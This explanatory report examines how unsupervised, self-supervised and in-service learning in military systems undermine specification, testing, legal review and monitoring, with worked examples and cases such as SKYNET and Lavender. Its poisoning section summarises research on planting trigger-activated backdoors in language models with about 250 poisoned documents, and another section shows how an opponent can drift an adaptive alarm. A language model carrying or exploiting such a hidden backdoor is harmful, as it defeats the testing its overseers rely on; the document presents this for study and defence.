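# Military systems that learn by themselves or rewrite their own programs, and what this does to human supervision

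## What human supervision of a military system relies on

Military systems that learn get some or all of their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Some find patterns in unlabelled data, and some keep learning after they enter service. Others contain programs produced by an automatic search, and some research programs alter their own code. The people in charge still have to keep each system's behaviour within what they intend. They do this through human supervision, which consists of specifying what the system should do, testing whether it does it, having lawyers review it, and monitoring it in use with the power to intervene.

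### Weapons that select their own targets

The stakes are highest with weapons. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This definition comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, and the United States military uses nearly the same words. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors compare the surroundings with a stored description of a target, such as the radar signature of a type of warship, and a match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where.

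The Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the U.S. Congress, noted in March that states have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states did agree in November to spend two years developing an international instrument on these weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the Pentagon distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A missile that steers itself towards a ship chosen by an operator is therefore only semi-autonomous, even if its steering is sophisticated.

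A weapon can meet this definition without machine learning, or even a computer. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim's weight sets them off and nobody decides on the individual explosion. More elaborate examples include guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, systems that protect tanks in a similar way, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), most of these ran on simple hand-written rules at the time. An air defence system, for instance, fires if an incoming object is moving within a certain range of speeds and along a certain path. The survey cites a 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which found 49 systems that met the ICRC's definition. These findings are old, and the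 2025 position paper describes a rapid integration of artificial intelligence into targeting. But a weapon can still have either autonomy or learning without the other.

### Models, parameters and training

The programmer of a rule-based program states what the machine should do in each case. In machine learning, the programmer instead writes a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an algorithm sets them from data. This process is called training, and the formula with its parameters set is called the model.

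A toy example shows what this involves. Suppose a radar has to tell drones from birds, and it measures two things about each object: its speed in metres per second, and how strongly it flaps, on a scale from 0 to 1. A very small model could compute

score = a × speed + b × flapping + c

and report a drone whenever the score is above zero. Here a, b and c are the parameters. With a = 0.1, b = −2 and c = −1, an object that flies at 20 metres per second without flapping scores 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, so the model reports a drone. A strongly flapping object at 15 metres per second scores 1.5 − 2 − 1 = −1.5, and the model reports a bird. Training starts from arbitrary values, compares the model's answers with the data, shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

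Suppose further training moves c from −1 to −3. The first object now scores −1, so the system classifies the drone as a bird, although no one has changed the program's code. With three parameters, an engineer can easily see what went wrong. But a modern neural network may have billions of parameters, and an engineer can learn very little about what the model will do by reading them one by one. According to the ICRC report of 2019, the developer does not know what the system has learned, so its output is much harder to predict than that of a program with hand-written rules.

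Developers normally finish training a model before they field it. The model is frozen if its parameters then stay the same until people replace them. Some algorithms keep adjusting their parameters in service, using the data they receive there, which is called learning in use, or online learning.

### Two meanings of "supervised"

In machine learning, "supervised" refers to the labels in the training data, not to whether a person is watching the machine. In supervised learning, people have attached the right answer to each training example, such as whether a radar track was a drone or a bird. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no answers attached, and the algorithm forms its own groups or picks out what looks unusual.

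Engineers also speak of supervisory control, in which a machine carries out a task by itself while an operator watches and can give instructions, take over or switch it off.

Whether a system was trained by supervised learning and whether humans supervise its use are separate questions. An armed force could use supervised learning to train a target recogniser on a million carefully labelled images, then install it in a munition that no operator can recall. It could also use unsupervised learning to sort ship movements into normal and odd, and have an analyst check every odd one before anybody acts. So we can't tell how much human oversight a system has just from knowing that it uses unsupervised learning. There may well be a connection, since testers can check a system's answers against labels, and not having them could make testing harder. But anyone who claims a connection has to show at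 which step people lose control, and how.

### The four steps

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in the American armed forces, sets out the steps. Its details may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. This puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The sequence of steps is less likely to change than the wording, because other engineering fields with dangerous machines work in much the same way.

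People first write a specification of what the system must do and the limits it must respect, in terms concrete enough to test. The directive requires, among other things, that a weapon complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input from the operator.

Testers check whether the system meets the specification, in simulation and in physical trials. The directive requires realistic conditions, including an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testing can never be complete because, as the 2019 ICRC report points out, testers cannot try every input or know what share of the possible outputs they have seen. They can therefore only estimate the probability that the system meets the specification.

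Even a good estimate may measure the wrong thing. Reliability is how consistently a system works as intended, while predictability is whether people know what it will do, and with what effects, in a given situation. A landmine is very reliable, since it goes off whenever something heavy enough presses on it, but nobody can predict who will step on it.

Legal review is a state's examination of whether it can use a new or modified weapon lawfully, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of the protocol's parties. Much of the review concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how parties may fight an armed conflict. Three of its rules govern attacks:

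- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilian objects or at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: attackers may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm to a minimum, and must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other rules.

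These rules address people, and people can only apply them to effects they can foresee. A commander using an ordinary weapon judges one strike on one target, but the ICRC position paper argues that a commander using an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might carry out, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for SIPRI, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) similarly conclude from the text of the law that lawful use presupposes that people can reliably foresee the weapon's effects, administer its operation within the rules, and trace what it did back to somebody responsible. They also record a disagreement over whether IHL requires human beings to make certain judgements themselves or is concerned only with effects, in which case any mixture of humans and machines is acceptable as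 long as the effects are lawful. Both readings require foresight, so a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict would be hard to use lawfully under either.

The fourth step, monitoring with the power to intervene, is the only one that takes place while the system operates. An operator must understand the situation at every moment, have enough time to react, and have a working means of taking over or switching the system off, such as a radio link. Both ICRC papers report that operators supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time, mostly in places with few civilians.

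Systems that don't fire weapons get less of this treatment. The U.S. Department of Defense directive doesn't cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or software that is not part of a weapon, and the ICRC's position paper leaves out programs that only advise the people who choose targets. Other rules may cover these systems, but the directive's full sequence applies to weapons, and much military machine learning is used for other things.

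### The assumption behind all four

Specification, testing and legal review produce statements about one particular system; a test report on version 4, for example, is evidence about version 4. Monitoring depends on these earlier steps, because an operator has to know how the machine will behave to judge when to step in, and that knowledge also comes from training on version 4. All four steps assume that the system in the field is the one people examined.

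The U.S. directive requires testers to check after any alteration that critical safety features still work, and to characterise any new operating state of the system. A weapon that has been through senior review needs new approval from three senior officials if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those approved before. The ICRC also interprets the law as requiring a state to review a weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets.

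More recent rules explicitly rely on systems staying the same. A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, signed on 28 September 2026, forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). It also sets a ten-day target for legal reviews. The Pentagon has since issued a corrected copy of what appears to be the same guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so the details may differ. The limit on repeat safety reviews is sensible for a system that stays the same, since a second review would mostly repeat the first.

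All these provisions require somebody to notice that the system has changed, and some time between the change and its first use. An ordinary software update meets both conditions, but both may fail when a model adjusts its parameters during a patrol. The word "substantially" is also a problem, because many small adjustments can add up to a large change without any one of them being substantial.

How far the assumption holds therefore depends on who changes the system, and when. Five cases cover most of the ground.

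| Case | Who makes the change | When | Does anyone examine it before it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | Programmers | Before fielding and at each update | Yes: reviewers can read the code and testers can run it |
| Frozen model | A training algorithm that engineers run | Before fielding only | Yes, by testing; the parameters themselves explain little |
| Model that people retrain and replace | A training algorithm that engineers run again | Between one version and the next | Yes, provided testers and lawyers repeat their work |
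| Model that learns in use | The learning algorithm, from whatever data the system meets | During operation | Usually not, unless designers hold updates back for a check |
| Program that rewrites itself | The program | During operation or between missions | Only if designers built in an approval step or an automatic check |

The first row applies in much the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the code. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats code from AI tools as unverified input. Under the guidance, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security before it reaches the fielded system.

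The condition in the table's third row is harder to meet than the table suggests. The U.S. directive requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data to correct unintended behaviour. This is a good safety measure, but it also means more versions and less time to examine each one.

The last two rows differ in what the system can change. When a model learns in use, numbers in its program change, like the c in the drone formula, but the rest of the program stays the same. Engineers therefore still know which calculation it performs and can set bounds on the numbers. A program that rewrites itself can replace the calculation, and possibly the bounds too.

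## Learning from data that nobody has labelled

In supervised learning, the training algorithm scores each setting of the parameters by how closely the model's answers match the labels. But armed forces often have a lot of data and few labels, because labelling takes expert time and enemies don't disclose which radars they have. The designer then has to choose a score that a computer can calculate from the data alone, and hope that a model that scores well will also be useful. The main methods are clustering, anomaly detection and self-supervised pretraining.

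### Clustering

Clustering algorithms sort data into groups whose members resemble each other. In the best-known one, k-means, the designer first picks the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres at random, assigns every data point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. In doing so it tries to make this sum as small as possible:

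J = Σ (x − m)²

The sum runs over all data points x, and m is the mean of the group that contains x. The algorithm can stop at a split that isn't the best one, so engineers usually run it from several starting positions and keep the split with the lowest J.

Take the six values 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 30. The best splits are:

| k | Best split | J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 30} | 593.5 |
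| 2 | {1, 2, 3, 10, 11} and {30} | 89.2 |
| 3 | {1, 2, 3}, {10, 11} and {30} | 2.5 |
| 6 | every value by itself | 0 |

J keeps falling as k rises, so a low J can't show how many groups there are. A common rule of thumb is to stop once adding another group reduces J only slightly, which would suggest three groups here. But suppose the values are the intervals between radar pulses, and one radar has two modes, one with short intervals and one with longer ones. An analyst counting radars would then want {1, 2, 3, 10, 11} in one group, while an analyst cataloguing modes would want to split it. Both would be working from the same numbers, with no labels to show which grouping is right.

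The units of measurement affect the grouping too. Suppose ship A is 100 metres long and sails at 10 knots, ship B is 100 metres long and sails at 30 knots, and ship C is 150 metres long and sails at 10 knots. With two groups, k-means puts the closest pair together. A and B differ by 20, and A and C differ by 50, so A goes with B. If the lengths are in kilometres, A and C differ by only 0.05, so A goes with C. Engineers normally rescale the features to comparable ranges before grouping, but that is also a decision about how much each feature should count.

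The designer chooses the features, their scale and the number of groups, and the data then determine where the boundaries fall. Whoever looks at the groups afterwards decides what each one means.

A cleverer algorithm would not make all these choices unnecessary. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered rules that take the distances between data points and return a grouping. He proved that no such rule can have all three of these properties:

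- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the grouping unchanged.
- Richness: every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: moving points closer together within groups, and further apart between groups, leaves the grouping unchanged.

A short argument shows why. By richness, there is a set of distances D for which the method puts all the points in one group, and another set E for which it puts each point in its own group. Suppose we shrink all the distances in E by the same factor until each is smaller than the matching distance in D. By scale invariance, each point must still be in its own group. But we could also get these shrunken distances by starting from D and moving the points closer together within their single group, so by consistency all the points must still be in one group, which contradicts the previous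 result.

The theorem has little bearing on human control. A rule of this kind always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can predict and test it. But somebody has to give up one of the properties, and a reviewer can ask which one and why. Fixing k in k-means, for example, gives up richness. The contradiction does not arise for all data. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) proves that a version of k-means satisfies all three properties when the gaps between the groups are wide enough. However, the proof assumes very large gaps, which are unlikely in crowded radio bands.

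### Sorting radar pulses and drone signals

Sorting radio signals is a natural military use for clustering. A receiver on a ship or aircraft picks up the pulses of every radar in range as one mixed stream, and software has to sort them by transmitter before anyone can identify a radar. Older software sorts pulses by features that experts chose, such as frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses. According to *BladeSEI* (2026), which introduces a data set for recognising individual radars, newer, software-defined radars can change these features from one pulse to the next, so a single radar may look like several to the older software.

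*Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026) combines labelled training with unlabelled sorting. A neural network turns five measurements of each pulse into 128 numbers, so that pulses from the same transmitter end up close together. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN then finds dense regions among the results. It doesn't require the number of transmitters in advance, and it can discard stray pulses as noise, but the designers still had to decide how many pulses make a group, and chose three.

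The researchers tested the system on 1,849 stretches of 256 pulses, each with an average of about nine active transmitters. The best version had an F1 score of 0.58, where a perfect sorter would get 1. F1 combines the share of pulses in a group that belong there with the share of a transmitter's pulses that the group caught. Because real intercepts are classified, the pulses came from a simulator, which also provided the labels used for training.

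*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) applies a similar idea to drones' radio signals. The system sets aside signals that match no known drone and clusters them into new types. The clusters mostly corresponded to the real types, but some types split into several clusters according to the drone's operating mode, the same ambiguity as with the six values above.

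All of this is research. What armed forces run on their own receivers is mostly secret, but in 2025 *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, still listed rapid adoption of machine-learning tools as something British signals analysis needed.

### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection is the search for data that don't fit the usual pattern. One common method trains a model to compress each example into a few numbers and then rebuild the original from them. With so few numbers, the model can only do this well by exploiting regularities in its training data. When an example breaks those regularities, the model rebuilds it poorly, and the size of the mistake, called the reconstruction error, serves as the anomaly score.

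Suppose that in a healthy gearbox, the vibration reading is always twice the torque reading. The model compresses the two readings into one number, t, and rebuilds them as t and 2t. A torque of 3 with a vibration of 6 gives t = 3, and the error is zero. But for a torque of 3 with a vibration of 9, the closest the model can get is 4.2 and 8.4, with t = 4.2. The squared error is 1.2² + 0.6² = 1.8, so an alarm set at 1 flags the gearbox. An alarm with a separate limit for each reading would have missed the fault, because each reading is normal by itself; a healthy gearbox has a vibration of 9 at a torque of 4.5. Real models do the same with many more readings and less obvious regularities.

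The designer chooses the readings, the amount of compression, the alarm threshold and the period of data that counts as normal. If the compression is too weak, the model learns to rebuild everything, including faults. The model learns the normal pattern from the data, so any hostile or faulty behaviour that was common in the training period becomes part of that pattern. A smuggler who has sailed the same route for years may get a low score, while a fishing boat with a broken engine may get a high one. The score measures how unusual something is, so people have to judge whether it is dangerous.

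The Royal Navy (2026) uses a tool of this general kind, called ADART, to look for unusual behaviour in the health data of Wildcat and Merlin helicopters. ADART can find such behaviour before the conventional threshold alerts go off. It went live this year with the squadron that monitors these aircraft. The tool only flags components for a closer look, and engineers make the maintenance decisions, so a false alarm leads to little more than an inspection.

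Navies also apply anomaly detection to the "pattern of life", the normal behaviour of people and vehicles in an area. Stiil, an AI architect at the Danish software company Systematic, has presented a system for flagging ships that depart from this pattern. NATO and more than 50 countries use the company's wider software suite, but we don't know how many use this function. According to Ruitenberg (2025), in *British-led force to use AI in tracking Russia’s shadow fleet*, the British-led operation Nordic Warden has used AI to determine when suspect ships in the Baltic approach areas of interest. If people specify the ships and the areas, a system reported as AI may not need unsupervised learning to give such a warning.

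### When real targets are rare

Suppose 10 targets live among 100,000 people, and a detector flags 90% of the targets and 1% of everybody else. It will flag 9 targets and about 1,000 other people, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it flags are targets. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 11,000 of the people who are not targets.

This is the base-rate problem, and it affects supervised detectors just as much. Missing labels make it worse because nobody can be sure of either the 90% or the 1% figure.

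The U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) ran into this problem more than a decade ago, when it tried to identify militants' couriers from mobile phone records in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET*, a set of leaked slides, shows that the analysts had only seven known couriers. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, citing the statistician Patrick Ball, reports that the NSA trained its algorithm on six of them and a sample of ordinary phone users, then tested whether it could find the seventh. The analysts had no labels for the ordinary users, so they drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. Nobody had checked these assumed labels, though nearly all were probably correct.

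At a setting that missed half the couriers, the algorithm wrongly flagged 0.18% of everyone else. The results table in *SKYNET* also covers a test on 55 million phones, and 0.18% of 55 million is about 99,000 people. After the analysts added more suspected couriers to the training data, the rate fell to 0.008%, or about 4,400 people. The miss rate is hardly more than a guess because it is based on seven cases. These figures do not show that anyone was killed because of a score. SC Magazine doubted that anyone was, although an expert it consulted also worried that such a small training set could make the results look too good.

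In a 2023 presentation, an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that Israel had first used in Gaza in 2021 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender, which rates Gaza's residents by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, or one built on the same technology. The Israeli military has acknowledged only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

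The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which people label some examples of the group they are looking for and leave everyone else unlabelled. The algorithm finds features that the labelled people share and searches for them in the rest of the population. According to a book by the unit's commander, relevant features could include membership of a chat group with a suspected militant, or frequent changes of phone. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person can become a target. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses, but officers could count these errors only if they knew who in the unlabelled population really belonged to an armed group.

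### Self-supervised pretraining

In self-supervised learning, an algorithm hides part of the data and trains a model to predict it. No one has to label anything, because the hidden part is the right answer. Suppose a text contains the words "the convoy crossed the bridge" and the algorithm hides the last one. Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the hidden word. If the model gave "bridge" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3, and if it gave 0.5, the loss is 0.7. Over billions of predictions, the model learns grammar, facts and writing styles.

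Image models often learn by a contrastive method instead. The algorithm makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping or rotating it, and trains the model to give similar internal numbers to copies of the same picture and different numbers to copies of different pictures. The choice of alterations affects what the model learns to ignore. If the designer rotates pictures of ships, the model learns to disregard which way a ship is pointing, which an analyst may want to know.

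Engineers call this stage pretraining because they usually adapt the model to a task afterwards, using a smaller set of labelled data. The designer chooses the data, which parts of it to hide from the model, and the loss function. The data determine which regularities the model learns, and nobody specifies them individually.

The Naval Research Laboratory's *AI/ML Foundation Models for SAR* (2022) describes American research on pretraining for synthetic aperture radar, which makes images with radar waves. The laboratory had many such images, but reliable labels were hard to collect. Military use of models pretrained on text is much further along. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that in August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal, alongside Gemini. Developers first pretrain such models on huge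 amounts of text, but then train them further on examples that people wrote or rated.

Unit 8200 has built its own language model, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. One source told the magazine that the training data contained 100 billion words of Arabic, some from intercepted conversations between Palestinians. Calls with no intelligence value were useful too, because the model needed examples of everyday spoken Arabic. When the investigation came out in March 2025, it was unclear whether the army had started using the model.

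It would help reviewers if each of a model's internal numbers stood for one property, such as a ship's size or its heading. Researchers call such a model disentangled. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee this. Here is a simple case. Suppose two independent properties, z₁ and z₂, both follow the same standard bell curve. Now define

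u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The numbers u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A model that stores u and v can fit the data exactly as well as one that stores z₁ and z₂, even though u and v each mix both properties. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist, and that the same is true for other distributions of independent factors.

The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images, and used labels to score them. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and main setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random numbers used at the start of training. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. When they tried the settings that had worked best on one data set and one measure on others, the result matched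 or beat a random choice 55% of the time.

Locatello and colleagues say the task may still be possible in practice if designers build in assumptions that suit the data. People may also still be able to control such a model, since testers can check its outputs without understanding its internal numbers. But the result means that a reviewer who reads an internal number as "heading", say, needs labelled examples to confirm it, and has to confirm it again after retraining, because a new random start may mix the properties differently.

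### Hidden behaviour from a few poisoned documents

Pretraining uses far more text than anyone can read, so an attacker may be able to insert malicious text unnoticed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker would need. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tried to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

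Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random word fragments. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The larger models got proportionally more clean data, and some of the smaller ones also got half or double the usual amount. The researchers trained three models for each combination, each from a different random start, for a total of 72.

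The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. If a fixed number is enough, a larger training set gives the attacker more places to hide the same few documents.

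The backdoor in this experiment made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour and easy to measure. More complex behaviours may need more poisoned documents. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The team didn't test whether backdoors survive the full safety training that commercial models go through, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive. Nobody has shown that such an attack works on a fielded military model. Still, ordinary tests are poorly suited to finding a backdoor, because a poisoned model behaves normally until somebody types the trigger.

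Labels would not solve this by themselves. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the labelled examples that they used to adapt a finished model. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. What protects a training set is knowing where the data came from and having somebody check them. Labelling often involves such a check, provided the attacker isn't the one writing the labels. An agency that trains on intercepted conversations has little control over the source, since the people it listens to may guess that it is listening. (An enemy can also mislead a system that is still learning in service, which is a separate problem.)

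### Whether testers can get labels

A model that learns without labels can still be tested with them. Testers freeze the model, collect labelled examples and count its errors, as they would for a model trained on labels. This is a good reply to the claim that missing labels weaken human supervision, and for many systems it is sufficient if there are enough examples.

Overhead imagery is the clearest case. An expert can usually tell whether a picture shows a tank, and the U.S. National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is paying for such judgements through a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over at most seven years, according to Breaking Defense. NGA officials call it the largest contract of its kind in the U.S. government. The agency also offers companies a 90-day process to validate their image-recognition models, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand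 grows for always-on intelligence*. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* notes that Maven, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled targeting software, uses image recognition trained on millions of labelled pictures. If a model pretrained on unlabelled images replaced Maven's current one, the NGA could test both on the same pictures.

Sometimes people can label the data later. When ADART flags a gearbox, an engineer can open it and see whether something is wrong. To find out what the tool misses, somebody also has to inspect gearboxes it did not flag.

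Labelling a test set requires deciding what the right answer is, and training without labels lets a designer put that decision off. For example, a designer can build a clustering system without saying whether it should count radars or their operating modes. Someone has to decide this before a tester can mark any of the system's answers. Missing labels therefore weaken the specification first, and testing suffers only if nobody fixes the specification.

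This fix only partly works for an enemy's new equipment. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) describes a system that classified 25 types of drone with 95% accuracy, and scored 96% when the test included types it had not been trained to recognise. But the researchers had recordings of those "unknown" drones and knew what they were. The test measures how well the system handles types its designers left out on purpose, and an enemy's next drone may differ from all of them. Simulated radar pulses have a similar weakness because the simulator contains only what its programmers thought of.

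General-purpose language models are also hard to test. Testers can label examples for one task, such as translating intercepted messages, and get a useful error rate for it. But chatbot users will ask for many other things, and no test set covers them all, let alone every phrase that might be a trigger.

The reply is weakest for systems that rate people. Membership of an armed group is often secret and sometimes a matter of definition, so even an investigator may not find out the truth. +972 Magazine reports that the Israeli army knew Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. Somebody presumably got this figure by comparing a sample of Lavender's output with other intelligence, which could contain the same mistakes. If the figure is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, it also leaves out the members Lavender missed. Freezing the model makes its scores repeatable, but testers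 still have nothing reliable to compare them with.

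## Learning that continues after a system is fielded

Test results may stop applying to a system whose parameters keep changing in service. Learning in use lets a system adjust to weather, damage or enemy tactics that its designers didn't foresee. But its behaviour then also depends on what has happened to it since the test, which may include events that an enemy arranged.

### The update rule

Most learning algorithms that adjust parameters step by step use some version of this rule:

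new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

The loss measures how badly the model did on the latest data. The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, so subtracting it moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss. The step size determines how far they move. A system that learns after it is fielded keeps applying this rule to whatever its sensors pick up.

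The simplest case is a model with one parameter, m, which tracks the usual level of a signal. If the loss for a reading x is ½(x − m)², the gradient is m − x. With a step size of 0.1, the rule becomes

new m = m + 0.1 × (x − m)

Suppose two identical alarms each keep a running average that starts at 50 and moves one tenth of the way to each new reading. An alarm sounds when a reading exceeds its average by more than 10. Both alarms receive ten readings of 45 and ten of 55, but the first gets the 55s first and ends with an average of 47.9, while the second gets the 45s first and ends at 52.1. Neither has sounded so far. If both now receive a reading of 60, the first alarm sounds and the second stays silent, although they run the same program and have received the same readings.

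To predict what such a system will do, a tester needs the algorithm, the starting parameters and every input in the right order. No tester has the full sequence of inputs before a mission, but investigators can reconstruct an incident afterwards from all three if the system kept a complete log.

### Drift, and how an opponent can cause it

The same alarm shows how an opponent can exploit learning. At the start, a signal of 100 would set it off. But an opponent who keeps each signal 9 above the current average never triggers it, and each reading raises the average by 0.9. After 50 readings the average is 95, and a signal of 100 no longer sets it off. An alarm with a fixed threshold of 60 would have sounded at the third reading, which is 60.8.

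The opponent only needs to know roughly where the average is. Staying only 5 above it also works, but takes 90 readings instead of 50. A smaller step size slows the attack but doesn't stop it. At 0.01, staying 9 above takes 500 readings. Designers could instead cap the average at 60, so that any signal over 70 sets off the alarm, but the alarm then can't adjust to harmless noise above 70.

Engineers call this kind of gradual change "drift". They also use the word for gradual changes in the surroundings, which are the usual reason for letting a model learn in use. Suppose a storm raises the background noise from 50 to 62. The fixed alarm would sound until the storm ended, and its operators would probably switch it off. The adaptive alarm would sound twice and then go quiet, as it should. But the algorithm cannot distinguish the storm from the opponent, because both produce a run of higher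 readings.

### Forgetting, self-made labels and fleets

Learning from new data can also destroy what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a recogniser has a parameter w that works best at 2 in snow and at 6 in summer, with losses of (w − 2)² and (w − 6)². After the winter, w is 2. Training on twenty summer images at a step size of 0.1 moves it to 5.95, and the loss on snowy scenes rises from 0 to 15.6. A value of 4 would have kept both losses at 4, but training moves w past it because the summer loss contains no information about snow. Large networks have far more parameters, and some setting may suit both seasons, but training only on summer images does not search for it. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the updates, if the system has room to store them.

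Labels are another difficulty. In the field there is usually nobody to supply them, so the loss again has to come from the data alone. A common choice for classifiers is entropy, which measures how unsure the model is:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the possible answers, and p is the probability the model gives to each. If the model rates an object as 60% likely to be a tank and 40% likely to be a truck, the entropy is 0.67. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.33. An update that reduces the entropy therefore makes the model more confident in the answer it already rates most likely. If the object is really a truck, the update makes the model more likely to mistake the next truck for a tank, and that mistake then feeds into the next update.

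Continued learning makes the members of a fleet diverge. A hundred drones may leave the factory with identical parameters and, after a month of learning in different places, each have a different model. A test of one drone is then weak evidence about the others. Operators could keep the fleet uniform by merging the updates from all the drones, but then an enemy who misleads one drone may affect all the others.

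### When models that adapt get worse

Researchers call this kind of learning test-time adaptation, in which a trained model keeps adjusting itself on unlabelled data while it is in use. Their experiments use everyday photographs that they have degraded with effects such as noise, blur and fog, rather than military images.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, examined a popular safeguard against errors that reinforce themselves. The system keeps two copies of the model. The "student" learns from each new batch of images, and the "teacher" supplies the answers it learns from. The teacher changes slowly, by averaging in the student's parameters:

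new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

The averaging is meant to smooth out the student's mistakes. But after n steps, the original parameters make up 0.999ⁿ of the teacher, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from earlier versions of the student, including their mistakes. If those mistakes make the teacher's answers worse, training on those answers makes the student worse too.

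The researchers compared this design with a frozen model and with a version in which the student learns but the teacher never changes. The table gives the share of images that each classified correctly.

| Design | Standard test sequence | Same sequence repeated 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Student learns, teacher follows it | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Student learns, teacher stays fixed | 28.8% | 31.3% |

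A tester who stopped after the standard sequence would have approved the second design, which ended up far worse than no learning. With another loss function, the model with a changing teacher fell from 35.5% to 22.1%, which was still better than the frozen model. Updating the teacher more slowly only delayed the problem. In one experiment, a teacher with a factor of 0.9999 did better than a fixed one over 20 repetitions but much worse over 100. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), which proposes its own method, also reports that its two closest rivals got worse over time.

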